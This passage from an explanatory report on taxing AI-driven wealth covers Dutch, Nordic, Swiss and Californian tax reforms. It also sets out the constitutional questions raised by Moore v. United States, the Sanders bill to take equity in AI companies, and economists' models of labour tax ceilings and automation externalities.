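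Senators feared that people would lack the cash to pay. The junior finance minister, Eelco Eerenberg, replied that this would affect only 0.4% of box 3 taxpayers. The bill would also have let holders of start-up shares pay only when they sold, if the company was no more than five years old and had turnover of no more than €30m. People who own 5% or more of a company already pay under a different part of Dutch tax law, and only when they receive a dividend or sell. The founders of a Dutch AI lab would probably have escaped the yearly tax, while someone with a few thousand euros in a share fund could have owed it.

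In September 2026 the cabinet gave way and proposed to tax gains only at sale. The finance ministry estimated the cost at about €15bn up to 2035 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *The box 3 tax changes*). This is a useful official estimate of the cost of waiting for a sale, even though the tax leaves out the largest stakes. An opposition member put the projected shortfall at €17bn and called it a blank cheque to the wealthy (Darroch, 2026, *Cabinet hopeful of securing majority for capital gains tax plan*).

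The Dutch lower house approved the change on November 12, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer stemt in met box 3-belasting op vermogenswinst* (2026). It also lowered the basic rate to 35.5% and added a higher rate for returns above €60,000 a year, Hart van Nederland's *VVD-fractie Eerste Kamer gaat voor belastingplan stemmen* (2026) reports. At the end of November, the change still needed approval from the Senate (Eerste Kamer).

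Taxing gains at sale isn't simple either, because banks must record what each customer paid for each holding. Savings and shares would come first, in 2029, and the cabinet wants other assets, including cryptocurrency, to follow in 2030. At a hearing described in the Eerste Kamer's *Deskundigenbijeenkomst over novelle box 3* (2026), the banks asked the government not to make them build systems for 2029 that they would have to change a year later.

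### Wealth taxes in Norway, Switzerland and Denmark

A wealth tax is a yearly charge on everything a person owns, whether its value has risen or fallen. At 1%, the example company's American owners would pay $2.8bn on their $280bn of shares, which is only 2.3% of the year's gain. If the company fell back to $400bn, they would still owe $1.6bn after losing $120bn. The government never has to pay refunds under this tax, but it collects little in a boom. It also needs the same valuations as it would for a yearly tax on gains.

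Norway's wealth tax is about 1%. Between 2021 and 2024, the country nearly doubled the effective rate on business wealth and raised the tax on dividends. Some very rich Norwegians moved to Switzerland, but a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, quoted in *Norway's Wealth Taxes Drive a Few Rich People Away* (Heidelberger, 2026), estimates that at most 100 people left because of the reforms. Wealth tax revenue rose by 71.5% and would have risen by 75% if nobody had left, so departures cost Norway about a twentieth of the extra revenue. The working paper found no significant increase in departures of start-up founders or inventors.

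These figures cover only a few years and only the wealth tax. The people who left were concentrated in the richest 0.1%, and Norway will also lose income tax on their future dividends. *Slår alarm* (Elmelund 2026) reports that Nikolai Astrup, a Conservative politician, fears it is too late to get the emigrants back. *Even Where They Still Exist, Wealth Taxes Are Costly* (Michel 2026) cites Norway, Spain and Colombia as evidence of avoidance, disappointing revenue and capital flight. *Stoltenberg slår tilbake mot milliardærene* (Fossen 2026) reports that Jens Stoltenberg, Norway's finance minister, thinks large tax cuts would be the wrong remedy. The working paper supports Stoltenberg on revenue so far, but it can't yet show what happens to the companies that the emigrants might have started.

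Norway also has an exit tax, which treats people who emigrate as if they had sold their shares on the day they left. Until 2022 an owner could move away, wait five years, sell, and owe Norway nothing. Since 2024 emigrants have had to pay within twelve years, either in interest-free instalments or in one payment at the end with interest. At a rate of about 38%, someone who leaves with an unrealised gain of $1bn and pays in instalments owes roughly $32m a year. A yearly tax on gains needs an exit tax too, because otherwise the owners who would owe the most could leave just before it began.

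Switzerland has taxed wealth for more than a century but does not tax most private investors' gains on shares. Ma (2026), in *One of the world's richest countries has taxed personal wealth*, reports that someone with $1bn in Zurich pays an effective rate of 0.7%. The number of Swiss adults with $5m to $10m still grew by 7.4% a year from 2000 to 2025. A modest wealth tax can therefore coexist with growing fortunes, though it may still affect them.

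Marius Brülhart and colleagues compared Swiss cantons that changed their wealth tax rates and found that cutting the tax by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years. By the same estimate, raising it by one point would cut reported wealth by about 30%. Roughly a quarter of the response came from people moving between cantons, which is easier than leaving a country. Much of the rest probably came from people changing what they declared, because Swiss banks do not report customers' balances to the tax authority.

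Danish banks report their customers' holdings to the tax authority. Denmark cut its top wealth tax rate from 2.2% to 1% from 1989 and abolished the tax in 1997. Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues found that taxable wealth then grew faster, especially among the very rich. Good reporting can limit evasion, but it doesn't stop people from saving less when the tax is high.

### California's billionaire tax

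In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, the largest wealth tax yet proposed in an American state. It would have charged people with more than $1bn a one-time tax of 5% on their net worth. The health-care union behind it expected it to raise $100bn, which would require $2 trillion of taxable wealth. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2% after opponents spent $378m, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026).

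The measure covered anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026, so leaving after that date would not have avoided the tax. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had started cutting their ties with the state in anticipation. Opponents warned that such departures would cost California years of income tax in return for a single payment. This is a stronger argument against a state tax than a national one, because Americans owe federal income tax wherever they live. Gov. Gavin Newsom opposed the measure but supports a national minimum tax.

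Founders with special voting shares objected that the measure presumed a person's share of a company was at least as large as their share of the votes. A founder with 10% of the example company's shares and 30% of the votes could have been taxed on $210bn instead of $70bn. The 5% tax would then have been $10.5bn, or 15% of the founder's actual stake, unless the founder could show that the presumption was wrong. Owners could have spread the payments over five years for an extra charge. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes with a much smaller share of its stock, made a deal with Meta to help him pay without losing his stake, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).

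The union plans to try again in 2028, but it would first have to overcome Proposition 42, which passed in the same election. It bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, and only another popular vote can undo it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). On the same day, voters in Washington State kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1m. The difference between taxing income and taxing assets may partly explain both results, though far less money was spent on the Washington campaign.

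### What *Moore* left open

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states according to their population, a limit that does not apply to California. The Sixteenth Amendment, adopted in 1913, removed this requirement for taxes on income. The question is whether a gain counts as income before the owner sells.

If the Sixteenth Amendment does not cover unrealized gains, Congress would have to divide the tax among the states by population, which would make it unworkable. A state with 1% of the people would owe $240m of the $24bn tax. If its residents owned only 0.1% of the $120bn American gain, or $120m, they would owe twice what they had gained.

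The Supreme Court considered a closely related question in *Moore v. United States* (2024). Charles and Kathleen Moore owned about 13% of an Indian company that sold farm tools. The company was profitable but paid them no dividends. A 2017 law imposed a one-time tax on American shareholders for such companies' past profits. The Moores paid $14,729 and sued for a refund.

The taxpayers in Moore v. United States lost by seven votes to two. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that the company had itself realised the income, and that Congress may tax shareholders on income their company has earned. The opinion expressly did not decide whether Congress may tax wealth or the rise in an asset's value. But four justices, two who agreed with the result and two who dissented, took the view that the Sixteenth Amendment covers only realised income. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that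 the Constitution contains any such rule. Because those four justices' reasoning counts against a yearly tax on unrealised gains, such a tax would need the votes of all five others.

Defenders of a general tax on gains in unsold shares can point to exceptions Congress has already made. It taxes securities dealers and holders of some futures contracts on each year's change in value, and it charges an exit tax on rich Americans who give up their citizenship. These rules apply to people who trade for a living, choose a particular contract or choose to leave, so a court could uphold them all and still strike down a general tax.

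Under the *Moore* ruling, taxing shareholders on their portion of the company's profit, whether or not it pays a dividend, is fairly safe legally. This would raise nothing from the example company's American owners, because their portion would be 40% of an $18bn tax loss. An interest charge at sale is also fairly safe, since the owner has realised the gain by then. Wamhoff and colleagues acknowledge the legal difficulties of taxing unrealised gains and recommend a stronger corporate tax as a backup.

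### Pension funds and foreign owners

Even if the courts upheld the tax, it would miss $180bn of the $300bn gain. Pension funds and charities hold $105bn of that $180bn. US law exempts pension funds from tax on investment gains because members usually pay ordinary income tax on their pensions later, so taxing the funds every year as well would tax the same gain twice. Charities' gains are untaxed as part of general government support for them. Companies that own stakes in AI labs, such as Amazon, are subject to corporate tax instead.

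Foreign investors hold the other $75bn. The United States generally does not tax foreigners on gains from American shares, and its treaties mostly leave the taxing of those gains to the investor's home country. A yearly tax would also be hard to collect from them, because without a sale there is no payment to withhold it from. If the company had to pay the tax on their behalf at 20%, it would owe $15bn, two and a half times its book profit.

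The exemptions could also shrink the tax base over time. If American individuals owe tax every year and other owners do not, the same share is worth more to a pension fund or a foreign investor, so individuals have a reason to sell to them. The 40% that US individuals own would then be an upper limit on the base.

The revenue other countries could raise from a tax on gains depends on where the shareholders live. If residents of the country where the example company makes $4bn of its sales owned 1% of the company's shares, their gain would be $3bn and a 20% tax would raise $600m. If they owned none, the tax would raise nothing there, however much AI they bought.

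## Can the tax be paid in shares?

A yearly tax on gains requires valuing the shares and collecting cash from their owners. A government could avoid both problems by making the company pay the tax in its own shares. If the example company has one billion shares, it can give the state half the company by issuing it another billion. The state then owns half whether the company is worth $700bn or $70bn, so nobody has to appraise it. To give the state a fraction *f* of the company, the company issues *f*/(1 − *f*) new shares for each existing one, so a 5% stake takes about 5.3 new shares per hundred existing shares.

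If a company pays the tax by issuing new shares, every existing owner's portion of the company shrinks, including those of pension funds and foreign investors that a tax on gains would miss. This method also suits a company that has little cash and an uncertain value. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, settled a class action by giving class members a 23% stake.

### From a yearly slice to half the company

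Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed such a tax in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares each year to an American Equity Fund. Landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in dollars, and the proceeds would go to every adult citizen. Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion, so the shares could have been worth up to $1.25 trillion a year. If the fund kept them, it would own 22% of each company after ten years and more than half after 28.

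In *Sharing the Algorithm*, law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025) prefer a one-time tax because even a low yearly rate would eventually give the state a controlling stake, which they want to avoid. They leave the rate to politicians but say it should be high enough to give the public a voice in the companies and low enough to keep private investors.

They also consider what kind of shares the state should get. If a company hands over the same mix of shares it already has, the other shareholders have the same interest as the state in profits being paid out, but the state then owns part of every business the company runs. If the company moves its AI into a subsidiary and hands over shares in the subsidiary, the public's stake is limited to AI, but there may be no outside shareholders to object if the parent keeps its profits low. Congress could also design a new type of security, with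 its own rules on votes, board seats and profits.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill, S. 4825, which reached the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would impose a much larger version of this tax. It would keep the single payment but raise the stake to half.

### What the Sanders bill would take

Every company above the bill's $200m threshold for AI receipts would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of every class, regardless of its charter's rules on issuing shares. A company that handed over too few would owe 60%. Because the rule applies to each class, the Treasury would also get half of any special voting shares. A founder with 10% of the example company's shares and 30% of its votes would be left with 5% and 15%.

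If the whole example company counted as an AI business, the Treasury would end the year with $350bn.

| $bn | Value at start of year | Value at year-end, before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| US individuals | 160 | 280 | 140 |
| Pension funds and charities | 140 | 245 | 122.5 |
| Foreign investors | 100 | 175 | 87.5 |
| Treasury | 0 | 0 | 350 |
| **Total** | **400** | **700** | **700** |

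The private owners gained $300bn during the year but lose $350bn to the tax. Someone who bought shares on the last day loses half the purchase price without having gained anything, while a founder who paid almost nothing for shares now worth a fortune keeps half their value. The tax applies to the company's whole value, so it has little to do with anyone's income that year.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) asks whether diluting retirement savers would take money from the average Americans the bill is meant to help. To some extent it would, because pension funds and charities lose $122.5bn in the example, and their members would get it back only through payments that go equally to people with no pension.

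The company would also owe the Treasury shares each time it issued more. When it delivered $6bn of shares to its staff, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury, even if it had promised the staff their shares before the law passed.

### The yearly payout needs a price

The Treasury can collect its half without valuing the company, but the U.S. Senate bill also authorises the fund to pay out 5% of its average market value each year, less running costs. To calculate that average, the Treasury would have to value the fund at the end of every month. For unlisted shares, it would use the latest sale price, an appraisal or another reasonable method, and would update the value at least once a year.

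A valuation error does less harm here than under a tax on gains, because no taxpayer's bill depends on it. But it could lead the fund to spend too fast. If the fund relied on funding-round prices that were 48% too high, the average error Gornall and Strebulaev found, it would pay out 7.4% of the unlisted shares' true value.

Funding the payout is a bigger problem than pricing the shares. On $350bn of the example company's shares, a 5% payout would be $17.5bn a year. The company pays no dividends, and if it paid out its entire $6bn book profit, the Treasury's half would be $3bn. Even if a company pays out all its profit, dividends can cover a 5% payout only if the company is worth no more than 20 times its annual profit. The example company is worth about 117 times its profit. *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the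 labs kept making no profit, he replied, "We will see what happens," and added that the public would lose nothing because it had not bought the shares.

The fund could sell shares instead. The bill seems to allow this, since it provides only that no payout "shall require" a sale, though Axios reads it as a prohibition. Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2026), in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, think the fund could sell regularly or let the government borrow against its holdings. If the fund covered the whole payout by selling shares and the share price stayed level, its stake would shrink from 50% of the company to about 30% in ten years.

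Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, which implies that the companies covered are worth about $14 trillion. A 5% payout would be $350bn, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American. Anthropic, at $1.5 trillion, would account for about a ninth of the total, so much of the rest has to come from chip designers, cloud companies and robot makers. Their share prices cover all their businesses, but the bill takes half of the AI business alone, and nobody knows what Amazon's AI business, for example, would be worth without its shops.

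Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would lower the company values behind the estimate. (The payment is yearly, not monthly as the headline states.) A forced break-up, a powerful new shareholder and a tax on future share issues could all make a company worth less, although issuing free shares to the state only divides its ownership differently. If these effects cut the total value by 30%, the fund would start at $4.9 trillion and the yearly payment would be about $700.

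Alaska's experience suggests that the payment would also vary for political reasons. The state has paid residents a dividend from its oil-funded Permanent Fund for decades. It paid $3,284 in 2022 (including a one-time supplement for energy costs), $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The legislature draws about 5% of the fund's average value each year and decides how much of that to pay as dividends. Alaska has about 740,000 residents and the fund holds $89bn, so the 2025 dividend took no more than about a sixth of such a draw. Most of the rest paid for public services. Congress would have the same choice under the Sanders bill, which allows spending on health care, education and housing as well as cheques. The AI fund would also be less diversified than Alaska's because it would invest in only one industry.

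### Why new capital would cost more

A one-time surprise tax on companies that investors have already paid for would not discourage investment. But the bill also applies to every company that later passes the $200m threshold, so investors would expect the tax. Suppose again that ten start-ups spend $10bn each, and only one succeeds, ending up worth $110bn. The state takes half of the successful company and nothing from the others, so investors get back $55bn of their $100bn. Under a cash-flow tax at the same rate, the state would have contributed half of the $100bn at the start.

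Companies that had already paid the tax in shares would face a different cost when they sold new shares. If the example company raised $10bn this way, it would have to issue the same number of shares to the Treasury for nothing, so the Treasury would still own half of the company, including half of the new money. The existing private owners would break even only if spending the $10bn made the company $20bn more valuable. If the company instead borrowed the money or used its profits, the Treasury would bear half the cost as a shareholder, so the private owners would gain from any project worth more than the $10bn it cost.

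The bill therefore favours companies that can pay for their own growth. AI labs have depended on selling shares, which Alphabet rarely needs to do. Paying staff in shares would also become less attractive. The example company could pay them $6bn in cash instead, but it already spends $12bn more than it takes in.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment in AI, but they expect returns to be high enough to keep investment strong. This is more plausible if the tax takes a small stake than if it takes half.

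### Debt, separation and moving abroad

A company can reduce the tax by lowering its value before the tax falls due. The bill would take effect 90 days after it became law. In that time the example company could borrow $40bn and pay it to its owners as a dividend. This would reduce the company's value to $660bn and the Treasury's half by $20bn.

Companies could also reduce the tax by moving assets out of their AI business. The example company would have to separate its other software, and the tax would apply only to the AI business. Suppose a fair division would leave the software business worth $100bn. If the company also moved patents and cash worth $50bn into that business, the Treasury would lose $25bn. To prevent this, officials would have to value everything that moved between the two businesses, which the payment in shares was supposed to make unnecessary.

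The definition of equity leaves another gap because it covers only stock in a corporation and interests in a partnership. Convertible notes like Anthropic's would fall outside it until the holder exchanged them for shares, when the company would owe the Treasury an equal number. Investors would have a reason to ask for cash instead of shares. They could also hold a contract that pays cash when the share price rises, which would give them the gain without any stock. The Treasury could write rules against such contracts, and American courts already treat some loans as shares for tax purposes, but mostly case by case.

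The bill would tighten the rules for AI companies that leave the country. Under present law, an American company that merges into a foreign one generally still counts as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the combined company. For AI companies, the bill would lower this threshold to more than 50%. It would also treat a company as American if its managers stayed in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income. Companies with substantial business in their new home country would be exempt.

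These rules apply to companies that leave, but founders could start the next lab abroad. The definition of an AI company is not limited to any country, but the United States would struggle to make a British company issue shares in breach of British law. Other governments would have the same difficulty with American labs. The country where the example company makes $4bn of its sales therefore could not realistically use this tax.

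### A tax or a taking?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. A tax is not a taking, so it matters which one the Sanders plan is. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the plan is a taking. It reasons that if Congress could seize half of a company's stock by calling it a tax, it could seize half of a house the same way. The post also argues that Sanders wants control of the companies, and that control is a central part of owning property.

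Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in empty shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The Court regarded shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think shares qualify too. They add that issuing new shares dilutes existing holders but takes no shares from them. They concede that nobody has tested whether courts would treat listed shares as interchangeable, as money is. The largest open question, in their view, is whether the government may set the tax bill itself in shares rather than dollars.

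A tax that took a tenth of the packers' empty shells is only a limited precedent for one that takes half the votes at Nvidia. Non-voting shares would be more like money and would weaken the argument about control. Congress could also let companies pay in cash, but someone would then have to value the shares.

Opponents could call this a direct tax, as they could a yearly tax on unrealised gains. The bill classifies the tax as an excise on AI activity, and Congress need not divide excises among the states. Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that their version is closer to a property tax in economic effect.

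### The state as shareholder

The president would appoint a seven-member commission from lists drawn up by leaders in Congress, with no more than four members from one party. The commission would vote the Treasury's shares and choose directors for each company. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where these goals conflicted with the company's profits. Reason argues that this would undermine the fund, since its payouts depend on those profits. If the commission slowed a dangerous project, the public would bear half the financial cost.

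The opposite worry is that a government with trillions of dollars in AI shares would hesitate to regulate the industry. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) points to Norway, whose large stakes in oil companies do not seem to have made them greener and, it argues, have held the government back on climate policy. Norway has still taxed carbon emissions from its own oil fields since 1991, so ownership does not rule out regulation. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute raises the same worry about the government's neutrality in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* (2026). The government already buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them.

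The economist Dean Baker's *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), an objection from the left, suggests a tax in shares that would avoid giving any president this power. It would apply to all companies, so no one would have to define AI. Each company would hand over non-voting shares equal to the corporate tax rate, such as 25% of its shares for a 25% tax. The state would then receive a quarter of whatever the company paid its shareholders, and deductions or profit shifting would not reduce its portion. The example company would owe nothing in cash until it paid a dividend, but the Treasury would already hold shares worth $175bn.

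### Gifts and purchases

AI companies have also suggested public funds, on terms easier for them. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that could pay citizens directly, and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI. The companies would donate the shares, and people in the industry expected stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Fortune (2026). Altman told Sanders in June that he agreed with public ownership in principle but could not support 50%. The next month he suggested a 5% stake from each leading company, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. For the example company that would be $35bn, a tenth of what the Sanders bill would take but far more than a 21% tax on its book profit.

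A gift of shares raises no takings question, though the government would probably need Congress's permission to hold them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard voluntary deals as a form of corruption. They expect companies to want something in return, such as lighter regulation, and to offer non-voting stakes that a later administration could give up.

The government could also buy shares at the market price. This would not discourage investment, and there would be no tax to avoid. But the government would have to pay the full $350bn for the stake in the example company. If the Treasury borrowed the money at 4% and the shares returned 8%, the public would gain $14bn a year on average. If the company fell back to $400bn, the public would lose $150bn and still owe the interest. The gain is a reward for taking that risk, so buying shares is an investment and not a substitute for a tax.

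Korinek and Lockwood recommend public funds mainly as insurance. Nobody knows how much income will move from workers to the owners of AI, and a fund that owns AI shares would grow if that shift reduced wage tax revenue. They want governments to set up such funds early, along with voluntary promises by companies to share exceptional profits, because these avoid the harm of taxing normal returns. Shares that the government buys or receives as gifts fit that argument. The Sanders bill fits it less well, because it would take half of every successful new company without sharing the losses of those that failed.

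## Who would bear these taxes, and what would they raise?

Governments would need a public AI fund, or a new tax on AI, mainly if income moved from workers to the owners of AI. The US government is exposed to that shift because about three-quarters of its revenue comes from taxing labour. Korinek and Lockwood put payroll taxes at about 36% of federal revenue and individual income taxes at 49%, with a fifth of that income tax revenue coming from business and investment income.

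### How much can taxes on work raise?

Korinek and Lockwood calculate a ceiling on labour taxes. Suppose capital receives a share *α* of national income and workers receive the rest. Let *ε* measure how strongly work responds to tax. If *ε* is 0.5, a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5%. The most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

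A higher rate takes more from each dollar of wages, but people then work less, and both output and wages shrink. Revenue peaks where these two effects balance, at a rate of 1 / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)). With *ε* at 0.5, the results are:

| Capital's share of income | Rate that raises the most | Most that labour taxes can raise |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% of output |
| 80% | 91% | 18% of output |

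All American taxes, including state and local ones, take about 25% of output. In the first row, taxes on work could in principle pay for all of government, but in the second they could not, even at a rate of 91%. No government would want to get near these ceilings, since a 77% tax would make output more than a third smaller than with no tax.

The formula gives a share of output, not an amount of money. If AI tripled the economy while labour's share fell from 60% to 20%, workers would earn as much in total as before, and the same tax rates on their income would raise as much money. Korinek and Lockwood accept that labour income could rise or fall in absolute terms.

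### Is the tax base eroding?

In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), the think tank ITIF estimates that labour's share would have to fall five percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined. ITIF applies a 17% tax rate to the lost wages and compares the result with the extra revenue from ordinary growth. For revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years, labour's share would have to fall from 57% to about 21%.

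This test is lenient because it measures only whether revenue falls in dollars. At ITIF's growth rate, revenue that stayed level for ten years would shrink by about a third relative to the economy, while the cost of pensions and public wages kept rising. The test is also harsh in one respect, because it assumes the government collects nothing from the income that moves to capital.

ITIF also argues that automation did not cause the past decline. It finds that the income workers lost went to housing, as rent and mortgage payments, and to the self-employed. The housing claim has good support. Wossnig cites a 2015 study by economist Matthew Rognlie that attributed much of the rise in capital's share to housing and to companies' price mark-ups. The self-employment claim is weaker, because business owners' income has been a fairly stable share of the total since the late 1980s, according to the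 Tax Foundation. That income can explain recent changes only if statisticians have changed how much of it they count as pay for work.

Haver Analytics, an economic data company, examined labour's share of income up to early 2026 and concluded that a dramatic AI-driven fall "hasn't happened yet". But the history of housing is a poor guide to what AI will do next, and AI may change the kind of income people receive before it changes the total.

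ITIF reports that companies' net dividends and interest payments grew by 52% between early 2015 and early 2026, while the income of households and government grew by 72%. Most of the growth in profit stayed inside companies, whose undistributed earnings rose by 168%. ITIF finds this reassuring because shareholders are not taking home a growing share. It is less reassuring for the tax authority, because shareholders owe no personal tax on those earnings until they sell their shares, and some never sell.

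John Iselin and Ryan Nunn, economists at the Yale Budget Lab, estimate that rapid AI growth would add up to $216bn, or 3.3%, to federal revenue in 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if labour kept its 2026 share of income. Even the larger gain would cover only about a fifth of that year's deficit, which the CBO expects to be $2.2 trillion, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

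The long-run debt projections that Gordon and Patel rely on contain a similar calculation. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider a scenario in which 6% of workers lose their jobs permanently and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of households. They estimate the tax rate on that income in steps:

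- Half of it is a normal return on new investment, taxed at about 10%.
- The other half is rent or income from existing assets. It bears the 21% corporate tax and then about 9% on shareholders' gains, or 28% in all.
- The average is 19%, which they reduce to 15% to allow for evasion.

Those households pay an average tax rate of 25.9% on all their income. After thirty years, AI lowers federal debt by 49% of GDP at a 15% rate and by 94% at a 25.9% rate.

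Extra tax revenue also contributes little in their mildest scenario, where everyone's income rises in proportion and debt falls by 39% of GDP. It accounts for only two of those 39 points. Thirty come from the assumption that spending, including benefits for people who have already retired, will lag behind a larger economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this, so some of the gain might not happen.

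### Who ends up paying?

The company that sends a tax payment to the government can recover some of it from customers, staff or suppliers. Those with fewer alternatives bear more of the tax. Suppose a 10% rise in the price of tokens would cut purchases by 20%, and a 10% fall in what sellers receive would cut supply by 10%. Customers would then bear a third of a small token tax and sellers two-thirds.

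The split between sellers and customers would change over time. While compute is scarce, sellers already charge as much as customers will pay, so a token tax would come mostly out of the profits of labs, cloud companies and chip designers. Once companies can build all the data centres they want, competition should bring prices close to costs, and customers would bear nearly all of the tax. The surcharges that followed digital services taxes show that large platforms will at least try to pass a tax on.

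Taxes on profit fall more heavily on owners. The CBO assumes that shareholders and other owners of capital bear three-quarters of the corporate tax, and that workers bear one-quarter because lower investment eventually reduces wages. Owners would bear all of a tax that applied only to economic rent.

A tax on business use of AI would also reach people who have never used a chatbot. If the insurer with the $2m token bill paid a 10% tax, and its competitors did too, premiums would probably rise. Spread over 100,000 customers, the insurer's $200,000 tax would come to $2 each. That is small for one product, but the price of every product made with AI would include some of the tax.

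### The case against taxing business inputs

Most economists would rather tax what households buy than what businesses use. Suppose a company sells households a program that takes $100 of the company's own work, plus testing. Its staff can do the testing for $100, or it can buy $95 of tokens from an AI lab to do the testing.

| What the household pays | Tested by AI | Tested by staff |
|---|---|---|
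| No tax | $195 | $200 |
| 10% tax on the program | $214.50 | $220 |
| 10% tax on the tokens and the program | $224.95 | $220 |

In the last row, the token tax adds $9.50 to the company's costs of using AI, and the tax on the program applies to that $9.50 too. This makes AI more expensive than staff, so the company uses staff, the household pays $220 and the government collects $20. A tax of about 10.3% on the program alone would also have collected $20, but the company would have used AI and the household would have paid $215. The household pays $5 more with both taxes because staff cost $5 more than AI before tax.

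In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved more generally that even a government that needs a lot of revenue, and wants to redistribute it, should leave businesses' choice of inputs alone and tax households' purchases and earnings instead. The proof assumes that the government can set a separate tax rate on each thing households buy or sell, that companies compete, that no rent escapes tax, and that no company's choices harm others in ways that prices don't reflect.

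AI makes all of these assumptions harder to defend. Korinek and Lockwood show that if evasion or home production limits how much a government can tax consumption, it should also tax the normal return on capital. A small tax of this kind barely changes investment but redistributes income at once. The best rate is higher if officials cannot tell rent from a normal return. A country that imports its AI has another reason to tax inputs, because a foreign lab may bear some of the tax out of its rent.

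### Tax what people use first, and AI capital later

Korinek and Lockwood use this reasoning to set out a sequence of stages for tax policy. In the first, AI replaces much human work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They argue that governments should then rely mainly on consumption taxes. Token taxes and digital services taxes fit this stage if they exempt businesses, but taxes on compute and robots don't, because they discourage investment.

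A consumption tax also falls on existing wealth. A constant 20% tax has the same effect as a 16.7% tax on all future wages plus a one-time 16.7% tax on the wealth people already have. Owners pay when they spend, and they gain nothing by waiting. Replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would take a rate of about 37.5%.

A consumption tax collects little from the richest owners while they spend only a small share of their gains. If a founder's shares rise by $30bn and the founder spends $40m, a 20% tax collects $8m that year. Governments could charge higher rates on larger spending by taxing income minus savings, but the founder would still keep nearly all of the gain, and the control that comes with it, until someone spent it.

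Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, favour taxing capital and sharing the proceeds. They argue that once AI can do every essential task, software will be easy to copy and the machines that run it will become the bottleneck. The owners of those machines would then receive almost all income, so only policies that spread this income or ownership of the machines would reduce inequality for long. The paper does not calculate which tax would do the least damage to growth.

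Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly only in a second stage, when AI systems reinvest most of what they produce. Wages and human consumption would then be too small to tax. In the simplest version, the best rate depends only on how much people discount the future, and is about 4% a year. If $100 of AI capital grew to $120 in a year, the tax would raise $4.80 and leave the rest to grow. If people care more about sharing the gains evenly over time, the rate rises to about 11%, because fast growth will make later generations rich anyway.

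Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that taxing capital needs to wait. Most countries already tax dividends, interest and company profits, and Weinzierl thinks they do so partly because it makes the economic system seem legitimate, a benefit that standard theory leaves out. It is also hard to see why AI systems would pay tax in the second stage if they really ran the economy without human control. Weinzierl regards displaced workers as the more urgent problem and would subsidise work instead of paying everyone a basic income.

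### When companies automate too much

Korinek and Lockwood's main analysis leaves out the harm that one company's automation does to others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model that harm in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model, displaced workers spend less and every company in the industry loses sales, while the company that dismissed the workers keeps all the wage savings.

Their illustrative figures, scaled up to jobs that pay $100,000, assume seven competing companies. AI can do each job for $30,000, a saving of $70,000. Each displaced worker spends $35,000 less on the industry's products. The seven companies share that loss equally, so the company that automates the job loses only $5,000 of sales. Some jobs are harder to automate than others. The extra cost of automating a job rises in a straight line, from nothing for the easiest to $50,000 for the 50th of every 100, and continues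 to rise at the same rate for the rest.

Each company automates as long as the extra cost is below $65,000, so it automates 65 of every 100 jobs. If the seven could act together, they would count the full $35,000 of lost sales and stop at 35. Compared with no automation, each company gains about $6,100 for every job it started with if they stop at 35, but only $1,600 if they go to 65.

A tax on profits would not change this. With a 21% tax, a company keeps 79 cents of each dollar it gains by automating, so any automation that was profitable before the tax is still profitable after it. A charge of $30,000 for each automated job would make the company take its rivals' losses into account, and it would stop at 35 jobs.

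Korinek and Lockwood would agree that a tax on rent does not change the decision to automate. They see this as its great merit, while Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see it as the defect, because the two pairs disagree about whether that decision is wrong in the first place.

The answer depends on several assumptions in the model:

- Owners spend none of their income on the industry's products. If they spend some, the problem shrinks.
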